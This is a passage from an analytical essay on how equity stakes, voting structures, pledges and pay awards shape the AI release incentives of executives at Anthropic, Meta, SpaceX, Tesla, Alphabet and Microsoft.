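By Jensen and Murphy's measure, Amodei gains about $13 for every $1,000 rise in Anthropic's value, four times as much as the typical American chief executive they studied. But luck changes the value of his stake far more than any single launch is likely to. His holding lost about $7 billion in the four trading days from the first trade to the close on 24 November, when the shares stood at $81.91. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, an executive should hold a small stake when results are this noisy. The noise doesn't remove Amodei's incentive, however, because a launch that makes Anthropic 1% more valuable still leaves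 him about $200 million richer than he would otherwise have been.

Anthropic's size also changes one of the earlier examples. A plan that added $10 billion to a company's value, with a 1% chance of bankrupting it, was attractive to shareholders when the company was worth $500 billion. At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the same plan would cost its shareholders $5.3 billion on average, and Amodei $69 million. His stake would then give him a reason to refuse, but only if the accident would ruin Anthropic. If it cost the company only $200 billion and outsiders bore the rest of the damage, the plan would make him about $100 million richer on average.

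### When the founders can sell

Each founder sold about $280 million of shares. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, criticised them for getting rich while ordinary investors lost money, although he accepted that their motives are impossible to determine. The sales look less sinister given their timing. *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the founders sold to the banks at the $83 offer price, which the banks had set before trading began. They sold about 1.4% of their shares, so they have lost far more on paper than they received in cash.

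The lock-up is stricter for founders than for other insiders. Employees and other insiders could sell 10% of their locked-up shares from the first trade, and employees can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. The founders must wait about 180 days, until roughly mid-May 2027, and may then sell 29% of their shares. For Amodei that would be 69 million shares, worth $5.7 billion at the offer price.

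This is close to the threshold in the earlier release example, in which three more months of testing raised a company's true value by $2 billion but lowered its share price in the short run. Waiting was more profitable for anyone who would sell less than a quarter of their holding before a failure could come to light. With 1.3% of the company, Amodei would gain $26 million by waiting if he sold nothing, but lose about $4 million if he sold the full 29% in May and any failure came to light later. The lock-up therefore removes most, but not all, of the financial reason to hurry.

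That date in May is the one to use for testing whether launches cluster before a lock-up ends. Other insiders' dates would be a poor test because a launch at almost any time in 2027 could fall shortly before one of them. MarketWatch lists share releases on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, with more roughly every two weeks after each earnings report.

### A majority of votes without the money

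The founders together own about 9% of Anthropic, but their joint company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Lichtenberg explains that new share issues cannot dilute this voting power. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the share, its votes are divided in the same proportion as those of the ordinary Class A shares, which the public can buy. The share lapses if the joint company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

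This arrangement weakens the takeover threat that Stein described, since a bidder cannot win a general vote at Anthropic if the founders vote together against it. Investors who dislike a delayed launch can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. The founders would be equally protected if they rushed a launch or spent too much on computing power. Studies of other companies with unequal voting rights suggest that wasteful spending is a real danger, and each founder bears only 1.3 cents of every dollar Anthropic wastes.

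If the founders disagreed about giving up profit for safety, the deadlock rule would let the other shareholders decide, and most of them presumably bought their shares to make money. But shareholders rarely vote on such questions directly. They elect directors and approve mergers, while executives decide when a model is ready.

The founders need revenue even though they control the votes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September. The founders would have to find that money even if they held no shares. The listing and the sale to technology companies brought in about $117 billion after costs, which for now reduces the need to impress investors with a launch before the next round of fundraising. Slowing growth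 may become the greater worry. Dina (2026) reports in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* that revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the quarter before.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, more than all the founders together, but their shares carry no general votes. Both companies supply Anthropic with computing power. Zinner notes that the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, for example over when Anthropic can draw on financing, but that this is not evidence that they have used those rights to pressure the company.

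### Trustees without shares

The founders' votes are enough to choose three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four, although its choice for one of those seats needs further approval. The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and appoint their own successors. One of the five trustee positions was vacant at the time of the listing.

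Anthropic has put people without a financial interest above an executive who has a large one, whereas critics of equity stakes usually want the chief executive to hold no shares. Under the earlier rule for a single decision, a trustee has no financial gain to weigh, so even mild concern about harm could settle the matter. A board majority can normally replace a chief executive, which gives Amodei a reason to consider what the directors the trustees choose think.

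The trustees are financially disinterested, but the directors, who oversee the company's decisions, may not be. One director, Chris Liddell, bought 60,240 shares at the offer price, according to Novaknown. They cost about $5 million, so a 1% rise from that price would add about $50,000 to their value. A founder would gain far more, but even a small holding gives a director a financial interest that the trustees don't have.

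The trustees may also lose a serious dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), an industry writer, concludes from the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A special class of stock gives employees other than the founders a vote on certain limited matters. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts these employees' combined equity at a reported $232 billion, an average of $44 million each for about 5,300 people. That total is considerably more than the seven founders own between them.

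If Mowshowitz is right, the people with the most money at stake can overrule the disinterested trustees. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to reverse a board decision, whereas Anthropic's would have a formal say. They might still side with the trustees, since many joined because of the company's stated concern with safety, and a person with $44 million can afford to lose some of it. But the argument that equity will not sway Anthropic then depends on the convictions of thousands of employees as well as seven founders.

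Anthropic's leaders seem to have noticed the problem. Recruiters have reportedly asked job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Amodei has reportedly worried that such large rewards make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. Besley and Ghatak's theory supports choosing people for their motives, but an interview is a weak way to do it. One candidate admitted he would not be happy with worthless stock, but others can guess the answer the company wants, and some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching before they apply.

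### Giving away 80%

All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropy. Amodei has explained this as a response to inequality. He fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and thinks the rich have an obligation to help prevent it. The pledge might also reduce his own incentive to favour profit, though that was not its stated purpose.

In the earlier example, an owner of 1.4% gains $140 million from a plan that exposes outsiders to $30 billion of expected harm. An owner who fulfills the pledge keeps $28 million of that and gives $112 million to causes. If the owner cares only about personal wealth, the pledge cuts the financial incentive by four fifths. But donors usually care what their money achieves, so the effect depends on how much the owner values a donated dollar compared with a dollar to spend. The table, in millions of dollars,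 leaves out status and control and uses the earlier assumption that concern about harm counts as much as $150 million.

| Worth to the owner of $1 given away | Money kept | Value of the gift to the owner | Concern about harm | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 28 | 0 | −150 | −122 | refuse |
| 50 cents | 28 | 56 | −150 | −66 | refuse |
| $1 | 28 | 112 | −150 | −10 | refuse |
| $2 | 28 | 224 | −150 | 102 | approve |

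Without the pledge, the same owner narrowly refuses, with a total of −10. The pledge makes refusal firmer if the owner values donations less than private spending, and approval more likely if they value donations more. The choice switches when the owner values a donated dollar at about $1.09 of private spending. A founder with $20 billion could easily be above that point, because another $100 million would not change their life but could pay for many vaccines.

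A generous founder who judged the good from donations and the harm from accidents by the same standard would still refuse, because the $112 million would have to do $268 of good per dollar donated to offset $30 billion of expected harm. The pledge is dangerous mainly when a founder is confident of the good their grants will do but doubtful about the accident. That combination is plausible, since a donor can name the charity and visit the clinic, while the harm in the example is a 1% chance of something that may never have happened before.

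The pledge is not legally binding. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reports that the filing describes the commitments as voluntary, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the founders can revoke them. A founder who later needed or wanted the money could keep it. But breaking such a public promise would be embarrassing, which gives the pledge some force.

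Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. He no longer owns these shares but still votes them. They were worth about $380 million at the offer price, only 2.3% of what he would have to give to fulfil the pledge. The other founders may have made gifts that the prospectus does not list separately.

Keeping the pledge would reduce Amodei's stake to about 0.26% of Anthropic and the seven founders' combined stake from 9% to 1.8%. The founders would still hold 50.1% of general votes, and Lichtenberg calculates that each could give away up to 98% of their shares and still have a say in how those votes are used. This should reassure critics who worry about greed, but not scholars who worry about votes without ownership, because the founders would have the same power and bear even less of the cost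 of a bad decision.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million non-voting shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price they were worth $70 billion, about three and a half times Amodei's stake, and a 1% rise in the share price adds $700 million to their value. Even a founder who had given away every share could therefore see a profitable launch as a way to raise money for good causes. The OpenAI Foundation's stake creates a similar temptation for an OpenAI executive who owns no equity.

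### What Anthropic has held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company later said it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and quickly became the best-known company in the field. Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023.

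Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot in 2022 is the best evidence against the idea that owners always hurry. The founders already had stakes, probably larger percentage stakes than they have now, and they gave up a chance to be first. However, nobody knew then how popular a chatbot would be, so the founders probably expected to lose much less by waiting than they did. Anthropic was also a small research company with few customers and no listed shares, so its willingness to wait then is weak evidence of what it would do with $900 billion of commitments.

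The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is more recent and probably cost more. The model was unusually good at hacking, so Anthropic offered it first to selected organisations that could use it to fix their software. An owner who cared only about the next quarter's revenue would have sold it more widely, but a patient shareholder with no concern for outsiders might also have limited the release, as in the earlier example of selling early access. An attack using the model would have hurt Anthropic as well as the victims, just before the company filed draft papers for a listing, and news of a model too powerful for general sale is good publicity.

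In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development on its own if it could not make its models safe enough, a promise that could have been very expensive for its owners. Mowshowitz also finds the newer position in the prospectus. As he reads it, Anthropic will let independent evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

A pause would cost Amodei about $200 million for every 1% it took off Anthropic's value, so critics have reason to be suspicious of the change. But Altman, who has no direct stake to protect, also wants a joint slowdown and keeps releasing AI models in the meantime. In the racing models, stopping alone makes nobody safer if a rival immediately takes the lead, whether or not executives own shares. The withdrawal shows that Anthropic was unwilling to promise a unilateral pause, but not whether equity was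 the reason, because competition alone would explain it.

Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that its decisions might not put short-term results first. The warning is consistent with the company's legal form, but it does not commit the company to anything, and it helps protect directors from investors who might later complain that they were not told. A delayed launch that visibly reduced Anthropic's sales would be better evidence that it puts other goals ahead of short-term results, especially if the danger fell mainly on people other than its customers.

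### Too little caution or too much

On the first day of trading, protesters outside the exchange called for a freeze on AI, Dina reports. Anthropic can be criticized for warning about the dangers of AI while competing to build ever more powerful models. Mowshowitz's summary of the prospectus gives this criticism some support. He says the core business plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of developing its successors, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

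Equity could encourage such a plan, since the founders would profit enormously if it worked. A founder might also pursue it out of a belief that someone will build self-improving AI and that Anthropic would do it more carefully, a motive Tan calls the saviour premium. The critics' objection would be just as serious if the founders acted on that belief, but taking away their shares would do little to answer it.

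Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its work and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to sound like a normal business, so the prospectus may understate what its leaders would give up. But they will now have to address investors every quarter. If they come to describe safety mainly as something customers will pay for, they may find it harder to defend a precaution that brings in no revenue.

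His other complaint is that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers support this. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke is a former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. They may be very good at noticing when executives mislead them. But they would probably need outside advice to judge whether a new model was safe to release, and much of the relevant expertise belongs to employees who hold equity.

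Fried and Reiter have the opposite concern, that guardians with no money at stake will sacrifice too much. They thought Anthropic's trust was safer for investors than OpenAI's structure because, when they wrote, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. In Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), Fried explains that the threat of removal would restrain the trustees. He expected them to push the company in their preferred direction but back off if investors strongly objected.

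The founders' new voting share changes who can apply that pressure. Outside investors can no longer win a general vote without the founders' support, and if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, the power to overrule the trust now belongs to the founders and employees. Investors may find this reassuring, since both groups lose money when the share price falls, but may also dislike depending on founders who have promised to give away most of their shares. Investors still ordered about six times the number of shares on offer, Novaknown reports, although the price soon fell below $83 in a weak market.

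Fried also says the arrangement would hurt investors even if the trustees never blocked anything. Managers need the support of the trust or its directors for some decisions, and in a fast-moving business, he says, that can "throw sand in the gears". A critic who thinks AI companies release models too soon would see the delay as a benefit. Fried considers the arrangement untested, and thinks other companies might copy it if it works for 10 or 15 years.

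## Meta, SpaceX, Tesla, Google and Microsoft, with controlling owners and paid managers

Anthropic's seven founders share control of the company, though each owns little more than 1% of it. Meta and SpaceX each have one controlling owner, who holds a majority of the votes and a very large stake. Hired managers run Google and Microsoft, and each owns a tiny fraction of the company they run. If equity were the main influence on when companies release AI products, it should affect the owners of Meta and SpaceX most and the managers of Google and Microsoft hardly at all.

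### Two controlling owners

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, held 341.8 million Meta shares in April 2026, about 13.5% of the total based on share counts in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). His shares carry ten votes each and nearly all other shares carry one, so he has 60.8% of the votes. He receives a salary of $1 a year, with no bonus or new shares. If Meta is worth $1 trillion, his stake is worth about $135 billion, and a 1% rise in the share price adds about $1.35 billion to his wealth.

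Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, owns xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and went public in June 2026. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put his stake at about 42% and his share of the votes at 79%. After the prospectus came out in May, Semafor put his share of the votes at 85%. Fortune (2026) reported that his shares were worth roughly $700 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation then expected. A 1% rise in their value would have added about $7 billion. According to BeInCrypto's *$1.75 Trillion SpaceX IPO Hardwires Elon Musk As Single-Point Founder Risk*, only holders of a special class of shares can remove him, and he controls that class.

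Owners with stakes this large have good reason to be careful with the company's money. Musk bears about 40 cents of every dollar SpaceX wastes and Zuckerberg bears 13.5 cents of every dollar Meta wastes, compared with 1.3 cents for an Anthropic founder. But protecting outsiders also costs them more. In the earlier example of a plan with a $10 billion gain and $30 billion of expected harm, an owner of 1.4% would refuse if they counted each dollar of harm to outsiders as a loss of half a cent to themselves. Zuckerberg would have to count it as more than 4.5 cents, and Musk as more than 13. These thresholds would be lower if another billion dollars means little to people who already have many billions.

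### Patience about profit

A controlling owner can accept low profits for years because other shareholders cannot vote the owner out or sell the company. In 2025, Meta spent about $21 billion, or 18% of its $117.7 billion in total costs, on Reality Labs, which makes its virtual-reality headsets. Zuckerberg's share of that spending was about $2.9 billion, before accounting for tax and any sales by the division. At SpaceX, the Starlink satellite business made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion last year while the AI business lost $1.2 billion, Semafor reported.

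Meta's directors defend the unequal voting rights by saying they let the company focus on the long term. The spending on Reality Labs may reflect that focus, or it may be a controlling owner spending other people's money on a favourite project. Nobody can tell which until the headsets succeed or fail.

An executive who can wait for profit can launch a product late, but can also launch it early at a loss. Suppose a company could offer a free AI assistant now, lose $5 billion a year on it for three years, and end up with users worth $30 billion. A manager who expects to lose their job over this year's earnings would delay the launch. An owner with a secure job and 13.5% of the company would launch at once, and their share of the net gain would be about $2 billion. Meta lists "Move Fast" among its core values, explaining that "we don't wait until next week to do something we could do today",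 and lists "Focus on Long-Term Impact" directly after it.

Zuckerberg still has some reason to care about today's share price. He has pledged 12 million shares as security for debts, and a lender might want more security if the price fell sharply. But those shares are only 3.5% of his holding.

The executives who report to Zuckerberg have more ordinary incentives. They receive bonuses, and shares that vest as long as they stay. The directors who set the bonuses use no fixed formula, but in 2025 they considered revenue in particular. The bonus plan creates a mild form of the multitasking problem, because it gives no set weight to progress on "societal issues related to our business", which was one of Meta's four priorities that year.

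Investors holding over $800 million of Meta shares have proposed that the company study linking executive pay to child safety, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility has published the case for the proposal (ICCR 2026). In March a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms. That is less than two days of Meta's 2025 operating profit, and Zuckerberg's share of the penalty as a shareholder is about $50 million. With more than 2,000 other cases pending, the eventual cost could be much higher.

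Linking executive pay to child safety might influence Zuckerberg's deputies, but not Zuckerberg, who gets no bonus and has enough votes to defeat the proposal alone. The dispute is also only weak evidence that ownership makes Meta careless, because a social network that sells advertising has a reason to keep teenagers online whoever owns it.

### Awards that name a product

Holders of ordinary shares gain from anything that makes the company more valuable. Musk has also received awards that pay him only if his companies reach particular targets, some of which involve products.

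Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, is betting its future on driverless cars and robots that depend on AI, though it is not a frontier AI developer. In November 2025, shareholders approved an award that could give Musk up to 12% of Tesla over ten years, with over 75% of the shares voted in favor. Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors on how to vote, had recommended against it (Meridian Compensation Partners, 2025). The award comes in 12 parts, or tranches, each worth about 1% of the company. To earn each one, Musk must reach both a market value target and an operational target (Tesla North, *Tesla Proposes $1 Trillion Compensation Plan for Elon Musk*, 2025).

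Four of the operational targets concern products, according to Basenor's *Elon's 2025 Tesla CEO Award*. One is 20 million total vehicle deliveries, and the others cover self-driving software, robotaxis and humanoid robots. The remaining operational targets are for profit. Stocktwits reports that shares Musk earns will vest between 2033 and 2035, depending on when he meets the conditions, and that he does not control their votes until he has earned them.

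SpaceX has granted Musk two more awards. The larger one depends on establishing a permanent colony of a million people on Mars. The other, which replaced an award he held at xAI, depends on building data centres in space with a capacity of 100 terawatts, many times the world's current electricity use.

| | Tesla award | SpaceX Mars award | SpaceX data-centre award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 423.7 million in 12 parts | 1 billion in 15 parts | 300 million |
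| Market value needed | $2 trillion for the first part, $8.5 trillion for the last | Steps of $500 billion, up to $7.5 trillion | 12 targets, up to $6.6 trillion |
| Other condition | An operational target for each part | The Mars colony | The data centres in space |

A single tranche of the Tesla award can reward speed. Suppose that in 2035, shortly before the award's ten years run out, Tesla is worth $2 trillion and Musk needs only one more product target to earn a tranche worth $20 billion. As in the earlier release example, another three months of testing would make the company $2 billion more valuable by preventing failures, but would also delay the product past the deadline. An ordinary shareholder with 1% of Tesla would gain $20 million by waiting. Musk would lose the $20 billion tranche, which is ten times what the testing would add to the value of the whole company.

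The pressure is much weaker when the deadline is far away. If Musk expects to reach a target in 2029, he loses little from a three-month delay, because he still can't sell the shares until 2033 at the earliest. The market-value condition can also encourage caution, since a robotaxi crash that frightened investors might push Tesla back below $2 trillion. An award like this is therefore most dangerous in its last year or two, when a target is close but not certain.

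The Mars award has no deadline, but Musk must still be running the company to receive it, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO With Absolute 85% Voting Power*. If each valuation step is $500 billion, the first three were already below the valuation at which SpaceX expected to list, so the main obstacle is the colony. The award therefore gives him no reason to hurry the next version of Grok. The data-centre award is more relevant to AI because it rewards Musk for computing power whether or not the models that use it are safe. But its target is so remote that it probably has little effect on decisions in 2026.

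Directors must also decide whether Musk has met the conditions. They have more room for judgement over what counts as a robotaxi or a working data centre than over market value, which anyone can look up. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's board certifies the result and that holders of the ten-vote shares, chiefly Musk, elect most of the board. In a letter published by FinancialReports, Tesla shareholders who opposed the 2025 award complained that it left the directors so much discretion that investors "cannot be confident of impartial treatment".

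Musk may not need to be paid to pursue these goals. In a video that Tesla filed before the vote, its chair, Robyn Denholm, described him as "motivated by audacious goals". If she is right, he might build robots just as fast without the award. He had also complained that he did not have enough say at Tesla, and for someone so rich the votes may matter more than the money. *SpaceX Grants Musk 1.3B Super-Voting Shares in $175B Compensation for $75B IPO* reports that the shares in both SpaceX awards carry votes from the day of the grant, so he has gained power there before sending anyone to Mars.

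### The hired managers at Google and Microsoft

Sundar Pichai runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet. After selling some shares in February 2026, he held about 2.8 million, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Sundar Pichai* (2026), worth around $860 million at the time. Williams's *Insider Selling* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, directly owned 486,763 shares after a sale in September. They were worth $244 million at the sale price. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists 7.4 billion shares in total, so Nadella owns about one in every 15,000.

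The table compares what different chief executives would gain from their existing shares if an AI product added $10 billion to the company's value.

| Chief executive | Part of the company | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, SpaceX | about 40% | $4 billion |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | 13.5% | $1.35 billion |
| Amodei, Anthropic | 1.3% | $130 million |
| Pichai, Alphabet | about 0.02% | about $2 million |
| Nadella, Microsoft | 0.007% | $0.7 million |
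| Altman, OpenAI | no direct stake | nothing directly |

Pichai and Nadella are much closer to Altman than to Zuckerberg. Nadella gains less than seven cents for each $1,000 increase in Microsoft's value. That is about a fiftieth of Jensen and Murphy's figure for a typical American chief executive, although their figure included more than gains on shares. By the earlier rule, even a faint concern about harm would outweigh a gain of $0.7 million.

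However, AI may affect these companies' value by far more than $10 billion. If investors came to believe that chatbots would replace Google's search engine, Alphabet could lose a tenth of its value, and Pichai about $86 million. A similar fall at Microsoft would cost Nadella $24 million. Pichai and Nadella could also lose their jobs, which Zuckerberg and Musk need not fear. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still sit on Alphabet's board, and directors who thought the company was falling behind could press Pichai to release models faster, however much stock he owned.

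A hired manager's pay also depends on businesses other than AI, which weakens the incentive to rush an AI model. Nadella's total pay fell about 6% to $90.6 million in Microsoft's latest financial year, and his cash bonus shrank partly because revenue from Xbox games fell, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*.

Alphabet has dealt with this dilution in one part of its business. In March 2026 it granted Pichai an award worth up to $692 million over three years, Fortune (2026) reported. Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) sets out the terms:

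| Part of the award | Target value | What decides the payout |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet performance shares | $126 million | Return compared with other companies in the S&P 100 |
| Alphabet restricted shares | $84 million | Staying in the job |
| Units in Waymo (driverless taxis) | $130 million | Rise in Waymo's value over three years |
| Units in Wing (delivery drones) | $45 million | Rise in Wing's value over three years |

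For every award except the restricted shares, he can receive between zero and twice the target number. About half of the $692 million depends on Waymo and Wing. That total counts their units at today's value, so he would make more if both companies did very well.

Nothing in the award depends directly on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, which affects Pichai's pay only through Alphabet's share price. Waymo's value, however, affects the award directly. If Pichai slowed Waymo's expansion to make the cars safer, and its value then fell short of the three-year target, he would lose units, although he could lose just as many after a serious crash. These terms are milder than Tesla's because they reward a rise in value rather than a number of cars on the road, and because he would lose only some of the units, not a whole tranche, for narrowly missing a target. Alphabet said that its board would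 keep "active oversight and direction" of important matters at both companies. That may be a safeguard against putting expansion ahead of safety, or it may only restate the board's authority.

### Microsoft's pay for security

Microsoft is the only one of these companies to have made security a factor in its chief executive's bonus. After a series of cyberattacks on the company, Nadella asked the board to cut his cash pay for 2024. His total pay still rose by more than 60% because most of it came in shares (Pringle, 2024), so the request barely affected what he earned.

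The next year, security counted towards executives' bonuses for the first time, according to EY's *Satya Nadella’s wage reaches US$96 million as Microsoft shares rise*. The board judged Nadella mainly on how he carried out the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's programme for fixing the weaknesses behind the attacks. PC Gamer's *Despite mass layoffs and a previous pay cut* gives his scores as 140% for security, 160% for products and customers, and 155% for culture, where 100% means meeting the target. His overall operational score of 151.67% is the average of the three, so security seems to make up a third of it.

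Operational results determine only part of the bonus. Nadella scored 117% on financial results and received a $9.56 million bonus. If his target was $7.5 million, or three times his salary, those figures fit a weighting of 70% for financial results and 30% for operational results. Security would then determine a tenth of the bonus, and his 140% score on security would have earned him about $1.05 million, roughly 1% of his $96.4 million in pay that year. He would gain as much from his existing shares if Microsoft's share price rose by less than half a per cent.

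A bonus of this size could still matter as a signal. An executive may not want to explain a low security score to shareholders, and staff may take security more seriously if they know the board is grading their boss on it. Microsoft extended the measure to other senior executives, to whom the money may matter more. But a score of 140% in the first year doesn't prove that Microsoft became safer, because the board sets both the standard and the grade. The company also had strong reasons to fix its security without any bonus, since lawmakers and regulators were demanding improvements and customers could leave.

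The measure is also narrower than what critics of AI companies mean by safety. It covers attacks on Microsoft's own products and systems, whose victims are mostly paying customers. An AI model that helped someone attack people with no connection to Microsoft could do enormous damage without lowering Nadella's security score.
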